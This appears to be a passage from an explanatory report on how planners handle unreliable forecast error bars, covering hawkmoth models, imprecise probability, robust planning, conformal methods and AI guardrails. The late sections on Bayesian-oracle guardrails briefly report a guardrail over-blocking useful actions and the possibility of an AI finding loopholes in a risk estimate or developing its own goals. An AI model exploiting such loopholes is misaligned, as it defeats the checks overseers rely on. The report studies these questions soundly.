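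They therefore asked how low the chance of disaster would have to be, if the safety analysis was flawed, for the risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which was about to start up, they took 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit and assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the analysis. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought anyone relying on a figure that low should justify it. The collider has since run for years without harm, as both its defenders and most of its critics would have expected.

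Independent arguments reduce the problem. If one argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and a second has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 100,000. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used three arguments in their 2008 analysis of whether the collider could produce dangerous black holes. One was that such black holes would decay quickly. Another was that, if they didn't, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The gain is smaller if the arguments share an assumption, as it is for an ensemble whose members share an error.

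No set of arguments can support an extremely small probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any realistic chance of a mistake in the arguments is so much larger than this that a planner's estimate would be effectively the same if the figure were 10⁻²⁰.

### A casino with a slightly wrong model

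Mistakes in a model can also matter when the stated probabilities are not extreme. The philosopher Roman Frigg and three co-authors tested this with an imaginary fish pond. Let r be the density of fish, as a share of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster in Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, believes that next week's density will be

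4r(1 − r).

The true equation has a small extra term. The forecaster's prediction for the following week is off by at most 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecaster doesn't know the exact density today, so it runs an ensemble from 1,024 possible values and counts how many runs end in each of 32 equal ranges.

The forecast was close to the distribution given by the true equation after two and four weeks, but by eight weeks the two hardly overlapped. The equation doubles small differences each week on average, so an error of 0.005 in the first week can grow to 0.64 by the eighth. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the test from 2,048 random starting points, the eight-week forecast was roughly right in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, it was about as misleading as in the first example.

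They then had the forecaster open a casino, using the four-week forecasts that had looked accurate. The casino paid £1/p for each £1 bet on an outcome it gave probability p. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each and knew no more about the pond than the casino did. In every round, each gambler bet a tenth of their money on outcomes with stated probabilities in one band, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their starting money, and the other two were broke.

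Frigg and colleagues also gave a casino £1 million at each of the 2,048 starting points. Most of the casinos went bust within a few rounds, and the last failed after 40. The losses were so large because the model underestimated the chances of some outcomes. If a casino gives an outcome a 1% chance when the true chance is 5%, it pays out an average of £5 for every £1 bet on that outcome. It can't make this up on outcomes whose chances it overestimates, because gamblers who bet on those can lose only their stakes.

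Frigg and colleagues conclude that even a tiny error in the structure of a nonlinear model compromises its ability to produce probabilities fit for decisions. A nonlinear model is one whose outputs don't change in proportion to its inputs. They call this problem the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which small errors in the starting conditions grow. They directed their criticism at British climate projections from 2009, which gave probabilities for details such as the temperature on London's hottest day in 2080.

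An ordinary calibration check would have revealed the casino's problem, though, and the casino could have corrected its odds. The gamblers chose their bets from the stated probabilities alone, so the seven who grew rich must have been betting on outcomes that happened more often than the casino said. The danger is greatest for forecasts that have no record to check, like those for London in 2080.

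### Does the pond resemble real forecasting?

In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (2016), Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin object that the argument is an analogy that generalises too far from one example, and that most of its claims are overstated. One difference is that the casino has to predict the state of the pond in a particular week from its state today, while climate projections concern long-run averages, which are supposed to depend very little on today's weather.

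The simulation partly supports this objection. By weeks 16 and 32, the forecast and true distributions had begun to look alike again, because both had spread out towards the pond's long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues reply that, in general, there is no reason to expect similar equations to have similar long-run patterns, and that a warming climate has no fixed pattern to settle into.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, question whether the two pond equations were close. The equations counted as close because the largest error after one week was small. Nabergall and colleagues prove that any change to an equation passes this test if it is scaled down enough. Equations that pass can therefore behave in almost any way later, and some stay close to the original forever. Frigg and colleagues chose one that soon went badly wrong, but this doesn't show that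 the errors in a weather model behave the same way.

The other part of the dispute is about structural stability, which a system has if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves its possible paths almost the same. Frigg and colleagues cite mathematical results suggesting that many systems lack this property, and conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should first show that the model is stable. Nabergall and colleagues answer that a system fails the definition if even one slightly changed version of it has very different paths, though all the other versions might give excellent forecasts. The solar system, for example, is not structurally stable, yet astronomers predict the planets' motions very well.

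Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, argue that these criticisms fail and that structural instability does limit what forecasts can achieve. But the 2014 paper describes its generalization from the pond to other systems as a plausibility argument, not a rigorous proof. Weather forecasting is also evidence against the broadest version of the claim. No weather model is exactly right, yet the best ensembles gave almost the correct chance of record heat three days ahead.

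The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Nabergall and colleagues accept that even the best climate models are unsuitable for some projections that policy might depend on, particularly regional ones. They attribute this to poorly understood climate processes rather than to a general law about nonlinear models.

Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, proposes the more useful question of whether a conclusion would still hold if its assumptions were changed in ways the evidence allows. A thermometer reading of −5°C is better evidence of frost than a reading of −1°C, because it could be off by more without changing the conclusion.

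Dethier's other example comes from astronomy. If planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, gravity must weaken with the square of the distance. If the sun is at the centre of the ellipse, the force must instead grow in proportion to distance. Because the planets' orbits are nearly circular, seventeenth-century astronomers could hardly distinguish the two cases with their instruments, so the shape of the orbits was poor evidence for the law of gravity. A tiny change in the assumptions reverses the conclusion, even though the example involves no chaos. A planner can check a forecast for this sensitivity by varying its assumptions, but this tests only the assumptions that somebody thinks to vary.

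### Error bars on the error bars

A stated probability may be wrong, so it seems to need its own error bar, which may also be wrong and need another, and so on. Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed, because that would require a further argument.

Bayesians reply that all these layers of doubt can be combined into one distribution. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15% should state 10%, and a planner deciding whether to put up a barrier this week needs nothing more. Doubt about the width of an error bar can be included in the same way. If the standard deviation of the river's crest is equally likely to be 1 foot or 3 feet, the chance of a crest above 55 feet is 1.1%. Under a single bell curve with the same overall standard deviation, 2.2 feet, the chance is 0.4%. Doubt about the standard deviation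 makes the tail fatter, and the planner can use the result like any other distribution.

The extra layer still affects how much a forecaster should revise an estimate after new evidence. Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% chance of a flood each year, but one's estimate carries the weight of 10 years of records and the other's the weight of 1,000. After a year with a flood, the first should raise the estimate to 2/11, or 18%, and the second only to 10.1%.

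In practice, the effect of each new round of doubt may also shrink quickly. Ord and colleagues apply their method to their own paper and suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and planners should take safety reports at face value. Their estimate of the risk, which they had raised from one in a billion to one in a million, then falls to about one in ten million. The first round of doubt changed the estimate by a factor of 1,000 and the second by a factor of 10. Later doubts may not always matter less, but a planner can act without settling all of them.

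The main objection is that the forecaster needs some basis for choosing the final distribution. Frigg and colleagues consider a proposal to assign a probability to every possible model and average the models' predictions. They reply that "every possible model" has no clear mathematical definition, that there is no natural way to spread probability over so many models, and that the models scientists can actually run may not include a correct one. A Bayesian can instead use a few models and reserve some probability for everything else, but it is unclear how much to reserve. Dawid's theorem also implies that a coherent forecaster must be certain that the final distribution is calibrated.

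### Sets of probabilities

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability distribution can explain. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet below pays the same prize.

| Choice | Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 1/3 |
| First | Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
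| Second | Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Second | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer red in the first choice, and black or yellow in the second. If they had a single probability distribution, the first preference would mean that they thought red more likely than black. The second would mean that they thought black more likely than red, because yellow wins with either bet and so can't affect the choice. Some people keep these preferences after hearing the explanation, and Ellsberg reported that Savage was one of them.

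Philosophers and statisticians such as Isaac Levi and Peter Walley developed imprecise probability, which represents this state of mind with a set of distributions, here one for each possible mix of balls. The best argument for it is that it can distinguish a known chance from an unknown one. A Bayesian with no reason to favour black or yellow gives black a probability of 1/3, the same as red, so a reader can't tell from the probabilities that only the one for red is based on a count.

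Howard Raiffa argued that people should abandon the Ellsberg preferences. In this urn, anyone who dislikes the unknown mix can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Their chance of winning is then half the chance of black plus half the chance of yellow, which is 1/3 whatever the mix, so they have no reason to pay extra to bet on red. The argument works for urns, but a town facing an unfamiliar flood cannot remove its uncertainty by tossing a coin.

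Planners often can't decide what to do from a set of probabilities alone. If the town's barrier is worth putting up when the chance of a flood is above 10%, a forecast of "between 5% and 20%" supports both putting it up and leaving it down. The planner needs another rule to choose between them, and different rules give different answers.

Learning is difficult too. If a planner who knows nothing about floods admits every possible prior, the set never narrows. After 3 floods in 20 years, some stubborn prior will still support almost any chance of a flood next year. Walley's solution was to limit each prior to the weight of a fixed number of imaginary observations, s. After k floods in n years, the probability then lies between

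k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s).

With s = 2, 3 floods in 20 years give a range of 14% to 23%, and 30 floods in 200 years give 14.9% to 15.8%. More data now narrows the range, but the planner has to choose s, which can be as hard to justify as a single prior. The ends of the range are also precise numbers, so the question of how uncertain they are comes up again.

Information can even make a set wider. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn that contains only black and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. They then reveal only that the results match, meaning heads with black or tails with yellow. Let q be the unknown chance of black. A match has probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, so

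P(heads | match) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q.

The chance of heads was exactly 50% and can now be anything from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the results had not matched, with 1 − q in place of q. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Some planners would do better, by their own standards, to refuse the information, which seems absurd. Defenders reply that the coin's result is now tied to the result from an unknown urn, so the planner does know less about it.

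Frigg and colleagues try a related approach in the casino. It sets its odds as if every outcome had at least some minimum probability, which limits the payouts on supposedly unlikely outcomes. With a minimum of 5%, two of the nine gamblers still made money. With 10% only one did, and with 20% none did. The figures behind these odds are no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 100%. With a minimum of 20%, for example, the casino could use 95% for an event and 20% for its opposite, a total of 115%.

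This protects a bookmaker, who can offer worse odds when in doubt. It helps a town less, because the town takes a risk whether it puts the barrier up or leaves it down. Frigg and colleagues also found that 20% was enough by testing it against the true equation, which no real forecaster has. They leave open how a planner should make decisions with such odds.

### Coarser reports

Parker and Risbey propose that the form of a forecast should depend on how much the forecaster knows. A full distribution is the most precise form. A forecaster who knows less might give a range with an approximate probability, or a range of plausible values without one. Someone who knows very little might give only the direction of change, or admit to knowing almost nothing.

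Their best argument concerns false precision. Suppose a planner will adopt a policy only if the chance of some event is above 65%. A scientist believes that the evidence supports only "60% to 80%" but reports 70% because the planner asked for one number. The planner goes ahead, although the scientist's real opinion doesn't clearly justify it. To prevent this, a forecaster who wants to issue a full distribution should first have to defend its shape and its 5% and 95% points. Forecasters can also imagine that the true value turned out to be 10% above the top of their range. If they can easily explain how that happened, the range is too narrow.

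This exercise can't reveal what nobody has thought of, but Parker and Risbey argue that forecasters can still judge when such surprises are more likely. The risk is higher if the system is complex, if people know little about it or are overconfident, if it has surprised them before, or if conditions are new. Most of this applies to the climate. For example, scientists did not foresee the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica because they didn't know how industrial chemicals, clouds and sunlight would interact there.

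The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, already reports some conclusions less precisely for this reason. In its fifth assessment, it lowered some conclusions from "very likely" (a probability above 90%) to "likely" (above 66%). The formal analyses had supported "very likely", but the experts thought those analyses omitted some sources of error. Parker and Risbey approve of the adjustment but would like the IPCC to explain why it chose "likely" rather than the even lower "more likely than not".

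The objection to coarse reports is that planners still have to act and will supply the missing numbers themselves. At Grand Forks, most people who received no error bar imagined one that was too narrow. Coarse reports are also harder to prove wrong, since "above 66%" is correct whether an event happens 70% or 99% of the time. Parker and Risbey also recognise that exaggerating the uncertainty may lead a planner to delay a decision that the evidence already supports.

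Leonard Smith, who worked on the pond simulation, has suggested publishing the model's distribution unchanged, along with the probability of a "big surprise", an outcome well outside the model's range. This applies the reasoning of Ord and colleagues to an ordinary error bar. If a model's 90% error bar is sound unless there is a big surprise, and the chance of a surprise is 20%, the bar will contain the outcome only 72% of the time (0.8 × 90%). On the IPCC's scale, that is a drop from "very likely" to "likely".

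Thompson and Smith argue in *Escape from model land* that decisions are more robust when planners use the best estimate of what will happen in the real world instead of the best result within an imperfect model. Publishing the chance of a surprise is one way to give planners that estimate. Weather forecasters can calculate this chance by counting how often outcomes have fallen far outside their ensembles. For the climate of the 2080s, the chance has to come from expert judgement, and the experts may be overconfident about it too.

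## What can a planner do when it cannot take the error bars on trust?

A planner that cannot take its error bars on trust can plan for a whole set of forecasts, widen the error bars after each miss, let someone else decide, or refuse any action that might be too dangerous. Uncertainty penalties and Bayesian shrinkage serve the same purpose. Each of these methods makes the planner rely less on its error bars, but more on something else.

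### Planning for the worst forecast in a set

Instead of relying on one distribution, a planner can list all the distributions it considers plausible and choose the action with the best worst case. If P is the set and u is the planner's utility, it looks for

max over a of ( min over q in P of E_q[u(a, Y)] ).

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule, maxmin expected utility, from axioms about choice. It explains the preferences in Ellsberg's urn, because the worst mix for someone betting on black contains no black balls. Engineers call the same formula distributionally robust optimisation and usually let P contain every distribution within some distance r of a central estimate. The robust rule for partly calibrated forecasts is another version, in which P depends on the tests the forecaster has passed.

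Suppose the town with the 10-unit temporary barrier has a forecast that gives a 4% chance this week of a flood causing 100 units of damage. It can also clear its basements for 2 units, which would reduce the damage to 60. The table shows how its choice changes as the set grows.

| Radius r of the set | Highest chance of a flood in the set | Choice | Expected cost in the worst case | Expected cost if 4% was right |
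|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | Do nothing | 4 | 4 |
| 3 points | 7% | Clear the basements | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| 10 points | 14% | Put up the barrier | 10 | 10 |

Clearing the basements is a cheap precaution, but the barrier is hard to justify. If the true chance is either 4% or 14%, the town would have to be at least 93% sure that it is 14% for the barrier to do better on average than clearing the basements. The maxmin rule does not account for how likely the worst case is.

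The obvious objection is that r is itself an error bar, and somebody has to choose it. With enough comparable cases, the data can supply it. Simeone gives a formula for n independent past cases with k possible outcomes:

r = √( (k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The true distribution then lies within r of the observed frequencies with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it does, the planner's true expected utility is at least as high as the worst case it calculated. A planner that instead treats the observed frequencies as the true distribution will overestimate the expected utility of any fixed action about half the time.

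For the town, with two outcomes and δ at 5%, a radius of 10 points requires 219 comparable weeks, and a radius of 3 points about 2,430, or 47 years. The formula is also cruder than necessary. If 9 of those 219 weeks had floods, the standard one-sided limit for yes-or-no events would put the chance of a flood below about 7%, and the town would clear its basements instead of putting up the barrier. So the method of calculating the set can change the decision, even with the same data and confidence.

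### Sets for changed surroundings

If conditions have changed, past frequencies no longer show how large the error bar should be. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a simulated car in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. They start with a conformal error bar on each obstacle's path and add a margin that depends on r, a limit on how far the distribution of prediction errors has shifted. With the measure of shift used in their tests, no error has to grow by more than r, so a margin of r is enough. If r is 0.3 metres, an error bar of 1.2 metres becomes 1.5 metres.

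They acknowledge that nobody can know r without some prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few paths recorded in the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions on record. To keep r small, they also train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for the current conditions. The car identifies those conditions from how fast the obstacles drift sideways.

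The tests covered ten environments, five of which the generative model had not seen in training, with a target of 90% coverage. When the car fixed its whole route at the start, it collided often with error bars calibrated on old data, and still sometimes with error bars calibrated on generated data without a margin. With the margin, coverage reached the target in all ten environments and the car was almost always safe. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even when coverage was poor. The method does not yet allow for obstacles that react to the car.

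### Widening the error bars after a miss

A planner that gets regular feedback can correct the width as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule for this. Let α be the miss rate the planner wants, and α(t) the rate the conformal method aims for at step t. After each outcome,

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ·(α − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the error bar and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the correction. Lowering α(t) widens the next error bar. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, the value used in their experiments, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05, so nine hits cancel one miss.

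The long-run miss rate approaches α whatever the data do, and the proof takes two steps. If α(t) falls below 0, the error bar becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome can't be a miss and α(t) rises. If α(t) goes above 1, the error bar is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and α(t) falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

α(T+1) − α(1) = γ·(αT − number of misses).

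Because the left side is bounded, the number of misses can never be far from αT. Dividing by γT gives

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

This holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. But with these settings and α(1) at 10%, the number of misses can differ from its target by as much as 181. The bound guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,000 steps, or 50 years of daily forecasts.

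Real data are usually easier to handle. Gibbs and Candès put 90% error bars on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and show four for which a fixed α clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility in the 2008 crisis fell outside the fixed method's error bars. With the adaptive rule, coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

A larger γ adapts faster but makes the error bars swing between too wide and too narrow. The 2021 paper's bound on short-term coverage assumed that the size of the shift was known. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) drops that assumption with a version that adapts to the size of the shift.

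### Why a long-run average doesn't prevent a fatal miss

The adaptive rule widens the error bar only after a miss, so it can't help a planner who can't survive the first one. In the town's case, the river would already have overtopped the levee. The rule also reacts gradually. With the settings above, the error bar would become infinitely wide only after 23 misses in a row.

Like other guarantees of average coverage, this one allows the misses to fall on the stormiest days. The proof depends only on the record of hits and misses, so it would also hold for a forecaster that issued infinite error bars on nine days in ten and empty ones on the tenth. For the same reason, the guarantee is easy to extend to new methods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the error bars are built but keeps the guarantee because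 it leaves the update of α(t) unchanged.

### Adjusting the planner's caution directly

Many misses are harmless. A robot on one side of a street can ignore a wrong prediction about someone on the other side. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore skip the error bars and adjust the planner's boldness, λ. If ε is the average loss the planner will accept and L(t) is its loss at step t, between 0 and 1, then

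λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η·(ε − L(t)),

where η is the learning rate. The planner becomes more cautious after a large loss and slowly bolder after small ones.

The guarantee requires a safe setting to exist. If the planner keeps λ at or below some value λ_safe for K steps, its average loss over those steps must be at most ε, whatever happens. The total loss after t steps is then at most

ε·t + (λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K.

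Suppose a loss of 1 means that a robot came within a metre of someone. If ε is 1%, η is 0.1, K is 10 and the robot starts 1 unit bolder than the safe setting, near misses can happen in up to 1% of steps plus 20 more. Those 20 extra near misses may be tolerable, but a guarantee that allowed 20 extra deaths would be useless.

The assumption that a safe setting exists is also stronger than any assumption adaptive error bars need. A forecaster can always issue an infinite error bar, but a robot may have no way to avoid a collision. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which applies the method to agents moving around one another, has to make the same assumption.

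Lekeufack and colleagues tested a robot crossing a busy junction among pedestrians recorded on video. At every learning rate, it crossed faster than a robot using adaptive conformal error bars. It avoided collisions when the learning rate was high enough, but collided with people when the rate was close to zero. The recorded pedestrians couldn't react to the robot, so the test doesn't show how the method would affect a real crowd.

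### Asking, waiting and finding out

A planner can also decline to decide. Simeone treats declining as one more action, scored by either a fixed penalty or the utility of what the person or system that takes over does. Declining is worthwhile when it scores better than the planner's own best action.

In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Their system, KnowNo, is for robots that take instructions from a language model. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the robot should ask which one. The language model lists four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a score. The robot keeps every option whose score is above a threshold set on 400 past scenarios. If only one option remains,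 the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person.

If the correct option is in the set and the person answers correctly, the robot takes the right step, so a guaranteed coverage rate for the set is also a guaranteed rate of task completion. The researchers chose the threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence over the choice of past scenarios. To be 99% sure of completing 85% of tasks, a robot calibrated on 400 scenarios has to aim for about 89%, so it asks for help more often. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest score the model gave to any correct step in each sequence.

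KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with. Its guarantee applies only to new scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. The robot also acts on a wrong option without asking for help if the model assigns that option high confidence and no other option passes the threshold.

Sometimes the planner can pay to learn more. Suppose the town thinks the chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, and a survey of the river would show which. If its only options are to put up the barrier or do nothing, it expects to lose 10 units without the survey and 7.5 with it, so the survey is worth up to 2.5 units. If the town can also clear its basements, it expects to lose only 8 units without the survey, so the survey is worth at most 0.5. A cheap action that works fairly well under both forecasts partly substitutes for knowing which one is right.

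Reversible actions help for a similar reason. The town can take down a temporary barrier when the river falls, and it can build a low levee on foundations strong enough for a higher one. Both cost more than a plan that turns out right the first time. They also depend on the warning arriving before the flood, just as deferring depends on a safe way to wait, which a car in fast traffic may not have.

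### Blocking actions that might be too dangerous

For some harms, a planner may want to block any action whose risk could plausibly be too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that does this for AI systems. It uses Bayes' rule to weight many theories of how the world works, then rates each action by the highest risk that any still-plausible theory assigns to it.

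A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least c times the combined weight of itself and all the more likely theories. Suppose four theories have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and an action's chance of causing harm under each is 0.1%, 1%, 20% and 90%, respectively. The weighted average risk is 3.1%. With c at 0.05, the guardrail drops only the theory with a weight of 1% and uses the highest remaining risk, 20%. The risk estimate falls to 0.1% if c is 0.5 and rises to 90% if c is 0.005.

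The guarantee comes from a fact about Bayesian learning. If the true theory is on the list, the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting weight is at most δ. So if c is smaller than δ times that starting weight, with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory and never underestimates the risk. This holds even if the data are not independent or their distribution changes.

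But c may have to be tiny. If the truth is one of 1,024 equally likely theories and δ is 5%, c must be below about 1 in 20,000. If a theory's starting weight halves with each bit needed to describe it, and the truth takes 1,000 bits, c must be so small that the guardrail has to take account of theories that are almost certainly false. Some of them may imply that every action is dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues saw this overcaution in a simulation. A program chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds and learned their average rewards as it went. If a reward passed a threshold, the game ended in an "explosion", so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. With c near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every option, and the program rarely exploded but earned little. With c near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as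 well as one that used the weighted average risk.

Small risks also add up. With a limit of 10% risk per action, many games ended in an explosion even when the guardrail used the true probabilities. Taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The proposal is related to the "guaranteed safe AI" programme, which Dalrymple and co-authors set out in 2024. That programme combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions against both. Bengio and colleagues list what their own version still lacks, including a limit on overcaution, an efficient way to find the most alarming plausible theory, and a way to turn a plain-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability. An AI that proposes actions might also learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate, as planners do when they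 search a learned model.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough forecaster. To decide whether a program is safe to run, for example, the guardrail has to tell sound code from code with a hidden flaw, which may take nearly as much intelligence as writing the code. Critics also question how much the Bayesian part adds. If the theories are neural networks trained on the same data, they may share blind spots, like the members of an ensemble. And if nobody can tell what outcome a network predicts, averaging over many networks doesn't help.

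Defenders reply that the model needs to cover only the things named in the safety specification. Engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake without modelling the whole climate. This approach works best for narrow rules, such as "never send data outside this channel". It is harder to apply to a rule against causing serious harm of any kind, because the model would have to cover almost everything.

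*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different danger, that the forecaster itself might develop goals. The training process never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, which removes one incentive to steer events. It also records most text as "someone claimed X" instead of "X", so the forecaster learns to explain what people say without imitating them. During use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm are too much higher with the answer than without it.

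They prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous forecaster ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous forecasters among those with a similar training loss, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous forecaster would be at most 1 in 1,000. The researchers argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

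These arguments are plausible, but the theorem can't establish them. The paper also specifies what converting text into claims must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It measures safety against the ideal Bayesian forecast, which can be wrong if the data reveal too little about a hazard. The paper doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, so even a forecaster with no goals of its own could approve a dangerous action because its error bars were wrong.

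### What caution costs when the error bars were right

The defences differ in what they waste if the original error bars were accurate.

| Defence | What it still assumes | Cost if the error bars were right |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for the worst forecast in a set | The set contains the truth | Protection against risks that aren't there |
| Adaptive error bars | The planner survives its misses | Widths that keep changing for no reason |
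| Adjusting caution directly | A safe setting exists | Extra caution after bad luck |
| Asking a person | The person is right, and there is time to ask | The person's time, and delay |
| Blocking actions by their highest plausible risk | The true theory is on the list | Useful actions that never happen |

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out the tradeoff precisely for adaptive error bars. In 10,000 independent cases, perfect 90% error bars miss 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A rule that holds the count closer to 1,000 than that has to distort good error bars to cancel out ordinary luck.

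Suppose a rule must keep the miss rate after T cases within κ/T^β of its target, for some constant κ. Gui and colleagues count the mismatches, which are cases where only one of the rule's error bar and a perfect one contains the outcome. If β is at most ½, the best rule has about √T mismatches, which is no worse, apart from constants, than learning the right width from independent data without this requirement. Above ½, the number grows like T^β. A planner can therefore have long-run protection with little increase in these mismatches if it lets the miss rate drift about as much as it would by chance. The best rule uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the number of misses is about to exceed the limit. The original adaptive rule with a fixed γ is stricter (β = 1) and keeps changing the width even when it is already right.

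Error bars that are too wide can also hurt a planner directly. *CCTR* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined systems that predict the movements of road users. Most of their error bars were too narrow, but about 14% were too wide, which can make a planner reject usable routes. Widening every error bar would make those cases worse. With one predictor and a standard planner, the error between the planned path and a human driver's path fell from 8.6 to 6.7 when the researchers multiplied all the variances by the same number. It fell to 4.6 with their full method, which chose a separate multiplier for each prediction and also changed the predictor's training. Driving like a human is only an indirect measure of safety, but a planner that strays less from normal routes has probably sacrificed less for the sake of caution.

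In other cases, better error bars hardly change the plan. Ivanovic, Itkina and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2024), gave the same cautious planner forecasts from two predictors, one clearly better calibrated than the other. With the better calibrated predictor, the planned paths were on average 0.449 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.454 metres with the other. The weaker predictor's errors were mostly about vehicles that didn't affect the route, and both predictors were accurate about the next moment. The test also returned the car to its recorded position at every step, so mistakes could not build up. Better error bars might have helped more if the car had continued from wherever its plan took it.
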